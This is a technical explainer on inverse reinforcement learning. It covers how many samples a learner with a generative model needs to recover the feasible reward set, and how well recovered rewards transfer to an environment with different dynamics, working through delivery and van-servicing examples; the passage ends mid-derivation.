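# How many samples inverse reinforcement learning needs with a generative model, and what its guarantees are worth in a different environment

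## Inferring a reward from an expert when the environment must be sampled

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies this function and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. An IRL algorithm instead looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people find it hard to put their aims into words and much easier to show what they would do. A reward is also easier to reuse than a copied behaviour. For example, a driver in a new town still wants to arrive on time but needs a different route.

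Whether a reward explains an expert's behavior depends on where each action leads. The learner usually has to find this out by sampling the environment, which takes time or money. Theorists have therefore tried to establish how many samples are needed, and whether a reward learned from them is still useful once the environment changes.

### Decision processes without a reward

The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Without its reward, it consists of a finite set of S states, a finite set of A actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and either a horizon H (the number of steps in an episode) or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward function r(s, a) completes the MDP. A policy π gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. If the MDP has a horizon H, the policy may also depend on the step.

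As an example, a driver makes a delivery in two steps. At the depot, the driver chooses between the motorway and a back road. The motorway leads to the state "on time" with probability 0.8 and to "late" with probability 0.2, while the back road leads to each with probability 0.5. Every action at the second step hands over the parcel and ends the episode. This is an MDP without a reward, with horizon H = 2. We can then add a reward of 1 for a handover on time, 0 for a late one, 0.2 for taking the back road (which has no toll) and 0 for taking the motorway.

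The value function V(s) is the total reward that a policy collects on average from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the average total from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation links the two, with the sum running over next states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The V on the right is the value at the next step, which in the example is 1 for "on time" and 0 for "late". The motorway therefore has a Q-value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the back road has 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. If the driver always takes the motorway, the depot has value 0.8. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), so under this policy the motorway has advantage 0 and the back road −0.1. A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage in any state at any step, so taking the motorway is optimal.

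In the discounted form, the process has no fixed end, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The Bellman equation becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The delivery example fits this form if the handover leads to a final state where the reward is always zero. The motorway then has a value of 0.72 and the back road 0.65 when γ = 0.9, but 0.40 and 0.45 when γ = 0.5, so changing γ alone changes which road is better. The quantity 1/(1−γ) plays the role of the horizon, since a reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

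### The inverse problem and its trivial solution

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the inverse problem for such processes, which is to find a reward function that makes an expert's policy optimal, given that policy and an MDP without a reward. They began by characterising all such rewards, which later became known as the feasible reward set. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, restate the condition in terms of the advantages of the expert's policy under the candidate reward. A reward is feasible if and only if every action the expert takes has zero advantage and every other action has zero or negative advantage. If the other actions all have strictly negative advantage, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

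This is the implicit form of the feasible set. It can be used to test a candidate reward but doesn't show how to construct one; an explicit formula came later. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the test is simpler when the reward depends only on the state. The immediate reward is then the same for every action and cancels out of the comparison, so the expert's action only has to lead to next states with the highest average value. For a fixed policy, values are linear in the reward, so each alternative action in each state gives one linear inequality, and a linear programme can search the set.

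For the delivery, write x and y for the rewards of the motorway and the back road, and g and b for the rewards of a punctual and a late handover. The driver's choice of the motorway is optimal, with H = 2, exactly when

x − y + 0.3 (g − b) ≥ 0

where 0.3 is the difference between 0.8 and 0.5. That is a single inequality on four unknown numbers, and a great many rewards satisfy it. The original reward (x = 0, y = 0.2, g = 1, b = 0) passes with 0.1 to spare. So does the reward of a driver who enjoys motorways and has no interest in punctuality (x = 1, everything else 0). Even a driver who prefers to be late passes, given enough fondness for motorways.

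All four numbers can also be zero. A zero reward makes all values and Q-values zero, so all advantages are zero and any policy passes the test in any environment. Slides from Brown University (2024) include the same observation beside the linear constraints. The zero reward is worthless as an explanation, since an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer one action to another. Ng and Russell called the surplus of solutions "degeneracy" and proposed choosing the reward that most separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Later algorithms used other criteria, such as maximum entropy.

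The zero-reward argument assumes that the expert optimises exactly and breaks ties arbitrarily. An entropy-regularised expert, who chooses at random but takes better actions more often, would respond to a constant reward by taking all actions equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore objects to the common use of the constant reward as proof that rewards are never identifiable. If the driver is entropy-regularised and takes the back road on one trip in four, that frequency gives information about how much worse the back road is. An exactly optimal driver would never take the worse road, so the size of the difference could not be inferred from their choices.

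When the expert is an exact optimiser, many rewards remain consistent with its behaviour, so any single answer depends on the rule used to choose it. A bound on the samples needed to find that answer would then reflect both the difficulty of learning the environment and the peculiarities of the rule. Metelli and colleagues gave this reason in 2021 for studying the whole feasible set, and Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, report that many theoretical works on IRL with sampling now target the entire set. However, every feasible set contains the zero reward, so even with a perfect estimate of the set, someone must still choose a useful reward from it.

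### What one query returns

A generative model is an oracle that takes any state and action the learner names and returns a next state drawn afresh from the true transition probabilities. The usual example is a simulator that can start from any state. In IRL, the oracle also gives access to the expert. In the finite-horizon version used by Metelli and colleagues (2023), the learner names a state, an action and a step, and receives one sampled next state and one action drawn from the expert's policy at that state and step. For example, a query about the back road at the depot might return "late" as the next state and "motorway" as the expert's action. The expert's action does not depend on the action the learner named.

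The learner uses these answers to count how often each next state followed each state and action, and takes the frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities. The expert's policy often takes fewer samples to learn. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one answer per state is enough to identify that action, while a probability such as 0.8 takes many samples to estimate accurately.

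With a generative model, a learner may fix the number of queries for each state and action in advance (non-adaptive sampling) or choose each query based on earlier results (adaptive sampling). A learner restricted to whole episodes must instead start at an initial state and can reach other states only through its actions. If even the policy most likely to reach some state does so in only one episode out of a thousand, visiting that state once takes a thousand episodes on average, while a learner with a generative model needs only one query to sample it. Metelli and colleagues note that a learner restricted to episodes cannot guarantee an accurate reward at every state, because some states may be almost unreachable, so the error must be weighted by how often policies visit each state.

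A fixed dataset is even more restrictive, because the learner cannot choose what to sample. If the data consist of the expert's own deliveries, every trip uses the motorway, so the learner cannot estimate the back road's 0.5 even from a million trips.

Generative access is thus a strong assumption. It requires a simulator faithful to the real environment and an expert who can say how to act in situations the expert would never reach. It is useful in theory partly because it removes the problem of exploration and isolates the statistical one. Lower bounds proved for a learner with a generative model also apply to a learner that can only sample episodes, provided both must meet the same standard of accuracy, because the first learner can simulate an episode by chaining queries.

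### Guarantees and bounds

Samples are random, so an unlucky set of them can mislead any method. Theorems therefore give "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, meaning that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the number of samples needed for such a guarantee.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, 185 motorway trips suffice to estimate the 0.8 probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the error to 0.05 raises the number about fourfold, to 738. Cutting the risk of failure tenfold, from 5 to 0.5 per cent, raises it only from 185 to 300. The number of samples grows as 1/ε² in the error ε but only as log(1/δ) in the risk of failure δ, and nearly every bound in this field follows the same pattern.

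What ε measures matters as much as its size. An error of 0.1 may refer to a reward, a Q-value or the performance of a policy, and converting between these can greatly increase the number of samples required. *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) gives an example from earlier work on ordinary reinforcement learning, where the known bound for accurate Q-values grew as 1/(1−γ)⁴ and the bound derived from it for a good policy grew as 1/(1−γ)⁶. At γ = 0.99, the second rate is ten thousand times the first.

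An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of samples with which a particular algorithm meets the guarantee on every problem in a class. A lower bound is a number of samples that any algorithm needs on at least one problem in the class. When the two agree up to a constant factor, they determine the minimax sample complexity, which is the number of samples the best algorithm needs on its worst problem. An ordinary problem may need far fewer. O(·) denotes an upper bound and Ω(·) a lower bound, both up to constant factors, and a tilde, as in Õ(·), means that logarithmic factors are also omitted.

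### The yardstick from ordinary reinforcement learning

To judge whether a sample bound for IRL is large, one needs a comparison, and the natural one is the easier problem in which the reward is known and only the transitions are not. Azar and colleagues analysed the plainest method for it. The learner queries every state and action n times, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that a total of about

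SA log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

samples gives every optimal Q-value to within ε. Before their work the best upper bound had (1−γ)⁴ in the denominator and the best lower bound (1−γ)². They also gave a lower bound with the third power. For the performance of the resulting policy, their upper bound held only when ε was small, below roughly the square root of 1/((1−γ)S).

The formula SA/((1−γ)³ε²) describes how the number of samples grows, but it is a poor guide to the actual number. The conference version, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012), states explicit constants. For 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, they give about 100 million samples, while the formula alone gives 160,000.

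The factor SA appears because each state-action pair has its own distribution over next states, and in the worst case a sample from one carries no information about another. Each distribution consists of S probabilities, but the bound has no further factor of S because, with a single known reward, the learner only needs the average of one value function under each distribution and can leave the individual probabilities rough. The factor 1/ε² is usual when estimating averages from samples, and the logarithm comes from requiring all SA estimates to be accurate at the same time.

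The cube improves on an older bound, in which 1/(1−γ) appears to the fourth power. In the older argument, the learner's estimate of the average next value has some error at every step, and over an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps these errors can add up to 1/(1−γ) times a single one. Values range up to 1/(1−γ), so Hoeffding's inequality bounds each one-step error by a term of order 1/((1−γ)√n). The total error is then of order 1/((1−γ)²√n), and setting this equal to ε gives n of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

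Azar and colleagues removed one factor of 1/(1−γ) from the sample bound by using the variance of the next value instead of its range. The next value cannot vary widely at every step of a path, because the one-step variances, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most 1/(1−γ)². Over about 1/(1−γ) steps, the standard deviations therefore sum to at most the order of 1/(1−γ)^1.5, compared with 1/(1−γ)² in the argument that uses the range. The number of samples needed grows with the square of this sum, so it scales as 1/(1−γ)³.

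No method can achieve a lower power, and a simple family of problems shows why. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, use states that give a reward of 1 for each step the agent remains in them. At each step the agent stays with probability q and otherwise moves permanently to a state with zero reward. The value is therefore 1/(1 − γq), which is very sensitive to q when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.9, raising q from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about 0.26 to the value; at γ = 0.99, raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 adds about 2.6.

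In the hard problems, most actions have q = γ, and one hidden action has q larger by (1−γ)²ε, which raises the value by an amount proportional to ε. The learner has to find that action among nearly SA candidates. Detecting a change of size d in an event of probability about 1−γ takes about (1−γ)/d² samples. With d = (1−γ)²ε, each candidate takes about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples.

Zurek and Chen built this family partly because they had found gaps in the 2013 proof of the lower bound. That proof considers only estimates that use samples from their own state and action, but in its hard problems a shared parameter makes other samples informative too. It also assumes that errors at different states are independent once the sample counts are fixed, which can be false when sampling is adaptive. Their replacement lower bound covers non-adaptive learners and the performance of the policy, and they prove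 an upper bound that matches it up to constants for every ε up to 1/(1−γ). For adaptive learners, the strongest lower bound in their comparison also scales as SA/((1−γ)³ε²), but with log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ), so only the logarithmic factor remains in question.

In finite-horizon problems, the horizon H replaces 1/(1−γ). If the transition probabilities can differ from step to step, the learner must estimate H times as many distributions, and the bound gains another factor of H.

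### Two kinds of shift, two kinds of error

The yardstick applies to a policy for the same environment that the learner sampled. A learned reward may also have to be used under different conditions, which can differ in two ways. The first is a visitation shift, where the dynamics stay the same but the policy being evaluated visits different states from those the data covered. For example, a dataset of motorway trips contains few late arrivals, while a driver on the back road is late half the time. Querying every state-action pair with a generative model removes this problem.

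In a dynamics shift, the transition probabilities, discount factor or horizon change between the source environment, where the learner observes the expert, and the target environment, where the learned reward is used. For example, roadworks might cut the motorway's chance of a punctual arrival from 0.8 to 0.6. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* counts a reward as transferable to new transition probabilities if its optimal policy under them agrees with the optimal policy for the expert's true reward. Taking more samples from the source gives no information about the roadworks. Even complete knowledge of the roadworks may not be enough for the reward to transfer, because the errors in a learned reward also come in two kinds.

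Estimation error comes from having finitely many samples. Suppose that, from 20 queries for each road, we estimate the chance of arriving on time as 0.70 by the motorway and 0.55 by the back road. The coefficient in the driver's inequality is then 0.15 instead of 0.3, and the true reward violates the inequality by 0.05, so the estimated feasible set wrongly excludes it. More queries reduce this error, which is the one that a PAC guarantee for the feasible set controls.

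Identification error is the error that remains even with infinitely many samples, because several rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a rival reward could be identical to the true one except that the driver does not mind the toll, so that y = 0. The motorway is the only optimal choice in the source environment under both rewards, by margins of 0.1 and 0.3, so an agent trained there on either would behave exactly like the expert. After the roadworks, the back road is better under the true reward, by 0.7 to 0.6, but the motorway is still better under the rival, by 0.6 to 0.5. An agent trained on the rival therefore loses 0.1 per delivery, and no number of queries about the original roads or the driver's behaviour on them would have revealed the mistake. Observing the same driver on different roads might have revealed it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement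 Learning (2026)* develops this idea for entropy-regularised experts, using a learner that chooses, within a budget, the dynamics under which it observes the expert.

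## From recovering one reward to recovering every compatible reward, 2019 to 2021

The first sample bounds for IRL were for a learner that estimates the transition probabilities from samples and uses these estimates to find one reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that does this, and knew of no earlier IRL algorithm with a formal guarantee. In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi, Concetti and Restelli changed the goal to estimating the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal, and most later bounds are for this goal too.

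### When a reward survives estimation error

Komanduru and Honorio work with a discounted MDP and a reward that depends only on the state. For example, suppose a van is either sound or worn each morning, and its driver either services it or skips the service. After a service, the van is sound the next morning with probability 0.9, whatever its previous state. After a skipped service, a sound van stays sound with probability 0.6, and a worn van becomes sound with probability 0.1. The expert always services the van, and γ = 0.9.

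For each state and each alternative action, there is a gap between the average next value under the expert's action and under the alternative. With a state-only reward, the expert's policy is optimal if no gap is negative. Each gap is a weighted sum of the S rewards, and the weights depend only on the transition probabilities and γ. For the van, the gaps are

0.3 × (R(sound) − R(worn)) and 0.8 × (R(sound) − R(worn)).

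The weights are therefore (0.3, −0.3) for the sound van and (0.8, −0.8) for the worn van. They do not depend on the discount factor here, but only because a service has the same effect in both states.

Komanduru and Honorio treat each list of weights as a point in a space of S dimensions. A reward makes the expert optimal if all the points lie on one side of the plane through the origin at right angles to the reward. If the points surround the origin, only constant rewards do this. (Komanduru and Honorio say that no non-zero reward does, but a constant one always works because it makes all actions equally good.) If the origin lies on the edge of the region that the points span, other rewards may work, but each of them makes some alternative action exactly as good as the expert's. Even a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can then make the alternative look better, so no finite number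 of samples is enough. Some reward makes the expert's action strictly better than every alternative in every state only when the origin lies outside the region.

They therefore assume β-strict separability, which means that, for some β above zero, there is a reward whose absolute values add up to 1 and under which every gap is at least β. The sum must be fixed because doubling a reward doubles all its gaps. The van problem has β = 0.3, which the reward of 1 for a sound van and 0 for a worn one achieves.

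This assumption rules out many ordinary problems. If two actions have the same transition probabilities in some state, no state-only reward can make one better than the other there. The assumption rules out the delivery example from the previous section because every action at the second step hands over the parcel and ends the episode.

### The upper bound of 2019

The algorithm computes the weights from the observed frequencies. It picks the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values among all rewards that make every estimated gap at least 1. This is a form of support vector machine, a standard method for separating points with a margin. The margin excludes the zero reward. With exact probabilities for the van, the algorithm could return a reward of 3.33 for a sound van and 0 for a worn one, since 0.3 × 3.33 = 1.

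Suppose now that every estimated weight is within η of its true value. The true gaps of the chosen reward then differ from the estimated ones by at most η times the reward's sum of absolute values. That sum cannot be large. If we divide the reward from the definition of separability by β − η, it meets all the estimated constraints, and its absolute values add up to 1/(β − η). The algorithm picks the smallest such sum, so its own reward cannot exceed this. Every true gap is therefore at least

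1 − η/(β − η),

which is not negative as long as η ≤ β/2.

For the van, this allows an error of 0.15. A learner might estimate that a sound van stays sound after a skipped service with probability 0.7, when the true probability is 0.6. The estimated weight is then 0.2, and the algorithm returns a reward of 5 for a sound van instead of 3.33. This fully meets the theorem's criterion for success, because a driver with that reward would also service the van every day.

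The remaining step is to find how many samples bring η below β/2. An error in the transition probabilities affects the weights at every later step, and Komanduru and Honorio show that an error of u in each probability becomes an error of at most 2u(1 + (d−1)γ)/(1−γ)² in the weights. Here d is the largest number of next states to which any one action can lead. Their theorem requires

m ≥ (64 / (αβ²)) × ((1 + (d−1)γ) / (1−γ)²)² × log(4SA/δ)

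samples, where every state has probability at least α of being the next one after the starting state. The preprint of June 2019 has S in place of d and so gives a rate of S² log(SA). In the conference version, Komanduru and Honorio improved this to d² log(SA), which is much smaller when each action has only a few possible outcomes.

These rates omit some factors. The probabilities of the S next states add up to at most 1, so α is at most 1/S, and the factor 1/α multiplies the bound by at least S. The proof also uses m samples for each action separately. With a generative model the learner can drop α, but it then has to sample all SA pairs. The same argument shows that it needs about half as many samples per pair as the formula gives with α = 1. In both cases, the total number of samples grows at least as fast as SAd² log(SA)/β² for a fixed discount factor, and it depends on the discount factor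 as 1/(1−γ)⁴.

In experiments on 30 random problems with 5 states, 5 actions and β of about 0.0032, the algorithm found a valid reward almost every time once it had slightly more samples than the number derived from the theorem. Ng and Russell's linear programme did much worse on the same estimates. However, the experiments used γ = 0.1, an effective horizon of barely more than one step, so they give no evidence about the fourth power of 1/(1−γ).

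### The lower bound of 2021

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then looked for a number of samples below which every algorithm fails. They constructed a list of problems with two actions and state-only rewards. The expert's action always leads to each of the S states with probability 1/S. The other action shifts these probabilities slightly, in a different direction in each problem. They chose the shifts so that no reward makes the expert strictly optimal in two of the problems. A learner that finds a reward making the expert strictly optimal has therefore also identified the problem.

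The construction uses a spherical code, which is a set of points on a sphere with a minimum angle between any two. Joining neighbouring points gives a solid with flat faces. The lines from the centre through each face form a cone, and the cones of different faces do not overlap. Each face defines one problem, in which the rewards that make the expert optimal are those in the face's cone, and the sides of the cone determine how the other action shifts the probabilities. With three states, for example, rewards form a plane if we treat rewards that differ by a constant as the same. Three evenly spaced points on a circle in that plane make a triangle, and its sides define three problems, each with a cone of 120 degrees.

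Fano's inequality limits how well anyone can guess which of K equally likely problems produced the data:

probability of a wrong guess ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log K

where I is the information that the data carry about the identity of the problem. With the shift that Komanduru and Honorio chose, one observed transition carries at most about 3.4/S units of information. Their main result uses the simplest spherical code, which has S points and S faces, so K = S. To guess correctly more than half the time, a learner needs about ½ log S units, and hence a number of transitions of order S log S. With 100 states, their exact formula shows that after 46 transitions any algorithm still fails at least half the time.

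They count the steps in a single trajectory, which starts in a state drawn uniformly at random and continues with random actions. Metelli and colleagues (2023) describe the bound as a number of trajectories, but in the proof it is the number of steps in one trajectory. The difference matters little in these problems, because every action spreads the next state over all S possibilities, so a long trajectory resembles a series of queries at random states.

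The upper and lower bounds are far apart. In the hard problems, β is about 0.7/S^1.5, every next state is possible and α = 1/S. For a fixed discount factor, the 2019 upper bound is then of order S⁶ log S, and the lower bound is of order S log S. If β is left free, the lower bound is of order log S/(S²β²). Komanduru and Honorio compared this version with five algorithms on problems with 7 states, 7 actions, γ = 0.1 and β of about 0.0032. With about as many samples as the lower bound or fewer, each of the five succeeded in fewer than half the trials. For these values, this lower bound is roughly 370 samples, while the upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is at least 1.4 billion for each action.

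Neither bound contains an accuracy ε, because a reward either makes the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities or it doesn't. In the van example, rewards of 3.33 and 5 for a sound van are equally correct, while a reward that even slightly favours a worn van is wrong. The bounds instead contain β, which depends on the environment and the expert, so a user can't choose it to suit the purpose as they could ε. If β is small, many samples are needed even when the user would accept a rough answer.

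### An explicit formula for every feasible reward

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues dropped the restriction to state-only rewards and set out to estimate the entire feasible set. They derived a formula for the rewards in this set to study how errors affect the set.

The formula follows from the Bellman equation. Take any feasible reward r and let V be the expert's value function under it. The advantage of an action is r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s), so we can solve for the reward:

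r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + advantage of a in s

The advantage is zero for the actions the expert takes. If we write the advantage of an action that the expert never takes as −ζ(s, a), with ζ(s, a) ≥ 0, we get the explicit form:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a) × 1[the expert never takes a in s]

The bracketed indicator equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

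Conversely, for any numbers V(s) and any non-negative penalties ζ(s, a), the formula gives a reward r under which the expert's policy is optimal. For the actions the expert takes, V satisfies the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so V is the expert's value function under r. All other actions have advantage −ζ(s, a), which is never positive, so none of them improves on the expert's policy. If all the penalties are positive and the expert is deterministic, its policy is the only optimal one.

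The terms with V form a shaping term, which shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, V(s), so their order stays the same. Potential shaping, a familiar way to change a reward without changing the optimal policy, works the same way.

For the van, suppose we choose V(sound) = 9.1 and V(worn) = 8.1. The formula then gives these rewards:

| State | Action | Average next V | Shaping term | Reward |
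|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Service | 9.0 | 9.1 − 8.10 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sound | Skip | 8.7 | 9.1 − 7.83 = 1.27 | 1.27 − ζ(sound, skip) |
| Worn | Service | 9.0 | 8.1 − 8.10 = 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Worn | Skip | 8.2 | 8.1 − 7.38 = 0.72 | 0.72 − ζ(worn, skip) |

Penalties of 0.27 and 0.72 give the state-only reward of 1 for a sound van and 0 for a worn one. If we lower the second penalty to 0.02, a driver with a worn van receives an immediate reward of 0.70 for skipping the service and 0 for doing it. Servicing is still better, by 0.02, because it makes a sound van more likely the next day. No state-only reward could describe this driver, because the reward for a worn van now depends on the action. Setting V and ζ to zero everywhere gives the zero reward.

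With a deterministic expert, we can choose S values and S(A−1) penalties, or SA free numbers in total. A reward also has SA entries, so the expert's behaviour only imposes the inequalities ζ ≥ 0 and doesn't fix any entry exactly. These inequalities leave an unbounded set of rewards even when the learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly, which causes the identification error described earlier.

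*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) adapted the formula to a finite horizon, where V and ζ may depend on the step h and the shaping term becomes V_h(s) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′). The paper's lemma misprints the minus sign before the sum as a plus. Metelli and colleagues restated it correctly in 2023.

### How errors in the estimates reach the reward

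In the explicit form, the expert's policy appears only in the penalty term and the transition probabilities appear only in the shaping term, so an error in estimating either one affects only the corresponding term. Metelli and colleagues proved an error-propagation theorem in 2021 that makes this exact.

Let P be the true transition probabilities and P̂ the estimated ones, and write (PV)(s, a) for the average of V over the next states after taking a in s. The theorem applies to any reward r in the true feasible set, with its V and ζ. The estimated feasible set then contains some reward r̂ such that, for every state and action,

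|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ(s, a) × 1[the expert never takes a in s, but the estimated policy does] + γ |((P − P̂)V)(s, a)|

The proof constructs r̂ by keeping V and ζ and replacing the true probabilities and policy with their estimates. If the learner overlooked an action the expert takes, r̂ gives that action a penalty of zero. Subtracting the two explicit formulas then leaves only the terms on the right.

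The transition part measures the error in the average next value, which can be much smaller than the error in the probabilities. If all the possible next states have the same value, confusing them doesn't affect the reward. In the delivery example, the learner estimated the chance of arriving on time as 0.70 by the motorway and 0.55 by the back road, instead of 0.8 and 0.5, so the true reward fell outside the estimated feasible set. The finite-horizon version of the theorem guarantees that this set contains a reward within 0.1 of the true one. The construction gives 0.10 for the motorway instead of 0 and 0.15 for the back road instead of 0.20, and leaves the rewards for the handover unchanged. With these rewards, the motorway is again better by 0.1 under the estimated probabilities.

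The policy part is zero unless the learner believes the expert takes an action that it does not take. Suppose the learner has never queried the worn state and guesses that the expert skips the service there. If the true reward is 1 for a sound van and 0 for a worn one, the penalty for skipping in the worn state is 0.72. For the guessed policy to be optimal, r̂ must omit this penalty, so r̂ is wrong by 0.72 for that action. A single query in the worn state returns the expert's action, "service", and removes the error.

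The learner needs only one query per state to learn a deterministic expert's policy, because the theorem depends on whether the expert ever takes an action, not how often. One query shows this for all A actions. A learner that samples every state-action pair already makes at least A queries in each state, so it needs no extra samples to learn the policy.

A randomising expert is harder to handle, but only when showing that every reward in the estimated set is close to some reward in the true set. Metelli and colleagues require this too, since otherwise the estimated set could contain every reward. Exchanging the two sets in the theorem gives this guarantee, but the policy part then covers actions that the expert takes and the learner has not observed. The learner therefore has to observe every action the expert takes in each state, not just one. If the expert takes some action once in a thousand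 times, the learner needs 2,995 queries in that state for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The paper avoids this by assuming a deterministic expert for its sampling results.

The construction can produce rewards outside the permitted range. Suppose the learner estimates that a sound van stays sound after a skipped service with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6. With V and the penalty of 0.27 unchanged, the new reward for skipping is 1.09, although all the original rewards lay between 0 and 1. A penalty of 0.36 would bring it back to 1, but the construction does not adjust the penalty. Metelli and colleagues pointed out the problem in 2023 and modified the construction to keep rewards within the range. In the same paper, they showed that if rewards must depend only on the state or have a fixed margin, the estimated and true sets can remain far apart however small the error in the probabilities.

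Lindner and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for a finite horizon, and *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has one for several agents acting together, again with one part for the policy and one for the transitions.

### From the theorem to a confidence width

The right-hand side of the theorem contains P, V and ζ, which the learner doesn't know, so to use the theorem it needs a bound it can calculate from its own samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither V nor ζ can exceed 1/(1−γ), the largest possible discounted total. The policy part is therefore at most 1/(1−γ) in a state the learner has not queried and zero in every other state.

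For the transition part, suppose the learner has sampled action a in state s a total of N times. The estimated average next value, (P̂V)(s, a), is then the mean of N independent draws of V(s′), each between 0 and 1/(1−γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, the likely error of this mean shrinks as 1/√N. Metelli and colleagues combine the two parts into a width for each state and action:

C(s, a) = (1/(1−γ)) × (1[no query yet in s] + γ √(2ℓ/N)), with ℓ = log(12SAN²/δ)

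With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward r̂ from the theorem then differs from r by at most C(s, a) at every state-action pair. The logarithm contains N² as well as the usual factor SA. The N² makes the widths valid at every stage, so the learner can check them during sampling and stop when they are small enough. The constant in front of ℓ also allows for negative rewards; for rewards between 0 and 1, half the width would be enough.

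For the van, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 queries for each state-action pair, the width is 0.64, which is of little use for rewards between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 540,000 queries per pair. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes every width 11 times as large and increases the number of queries needed for a given width more than 121-fold.

The actual error is usually much smaller. After 10,000 queries, the estimate of the 0.6 probability is typically off by about 0.005. The two values in the example differ by 1, so the error in the reward is around 0.004, less than a hundredth of the width. Most of this gap arises because the general formula for the width allows the values of next states to differ by as much as 1/(1−γ) = 10. In the van problem they can never differ by more than 1, since a service has the same effect on a sound van as on a worn one.

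The widths shrink at a rate that does not depend on S, apart from the logarithm. Hoeffding's inequality gives this rate only if the function V is fixed before the samples arrive. The theorem with the two sets exchanged uses a value function V̂ that depends on the estimated probabilities, and therefore on the samples. Metelli and colleagues apply the same width to V̂, but Hoeffding's inequality alone does not justify this step.

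A similar difficulty arises if the guarantee has to hold for all feasible rewards at once. For any set of samples, some V will assign high values to the states that happened to come up too often, and its average will be further off than a typical V's. In 2021 Metelli and colleagues derived their sample bound from the widths for one chosen pair of rewards, one from each set. Their later guarantee for the whole set required a stronger inequality and an extra factor of S.

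## The first generative-model bound, judged in a different environment, 2021

A confidence width limits the error in a learned reward, but people who use the reward care more about the behaviour it produces, often in a different environment from the expert's. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues therefore measured accuracy in a second environment. They described their result as, to their knowledge, the first sample complexity bound for IRL. Komanduru and Honorio had published one in 2019, but it covered only rewards that depend on the state alone, and it didn't let the user choose the accuracy. The 2021 bound was the first for a learner that queries a generative model until it reaches an accuracy ε chosen by the user.

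### The source, the target and the assumption that links them

The learner has a generative model of the source environment, where the expert is deterministic. The target environment has the same states and actions, but its transition probabilities and discount factor γ′ may differ. The learner knows the target exactly but never sees the expert act there. For example, a haulage firm might question a driver in a simulator of one region and then plan routes in another region whose traffic it knows in detail. All the sampling error comes from the source, because once the learner has a reward, it can compute the best policy for the target without further samples.

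However, two rewards can explain the same behaviour in the source and call for different behaviour in the target, as they did when roadworks slowed the motorway. Metelli and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every reward feasible in the source is also feasible in the target, which means that the policy the expert would follow in the target must be optimal under each of these rewards.

Metelli and colleagues consider this inclusion assumption unavoidable in their setting. When the expert takes an action, the learner can tell that the action is optimal, but not how much worse the others are. In the delivery example, this margin determined which road was better after the roadworks. They mention two ways to learn more, both of which change the problem. The learner could observe the expert in several environments or assume an entropy-regularised expert, whose action frequencies reveal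 the Q-values up to their scale and a constant for each state.

The assumption is severe. A reward for copying the expert is feasible in any source, so the assumption forces the expert to behave identically in both environments. The sample bound can be derived without the assumption, which matters only for what the bound means. It ensures that a reward that explains the expert's behavior in the source also explains what the expert would do in the target.

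### From reward error to Q-value error

Metelli and colleagues use two simulation lemmas to work out how an error in the reward affects the target. The first one concerns optimal Q-values. Let r be a true reward and r̂ an estimated one, and let π* and π̂ be optimal policies for them in the target. For any policy π, write D(π) for the average discounted total of r − r̂ that it collects in the target after starting with action a in state s. Then

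D(π̂) ≤ Q*(s, a; r) − Q*(s, a; r̂) ≤ D(π*)

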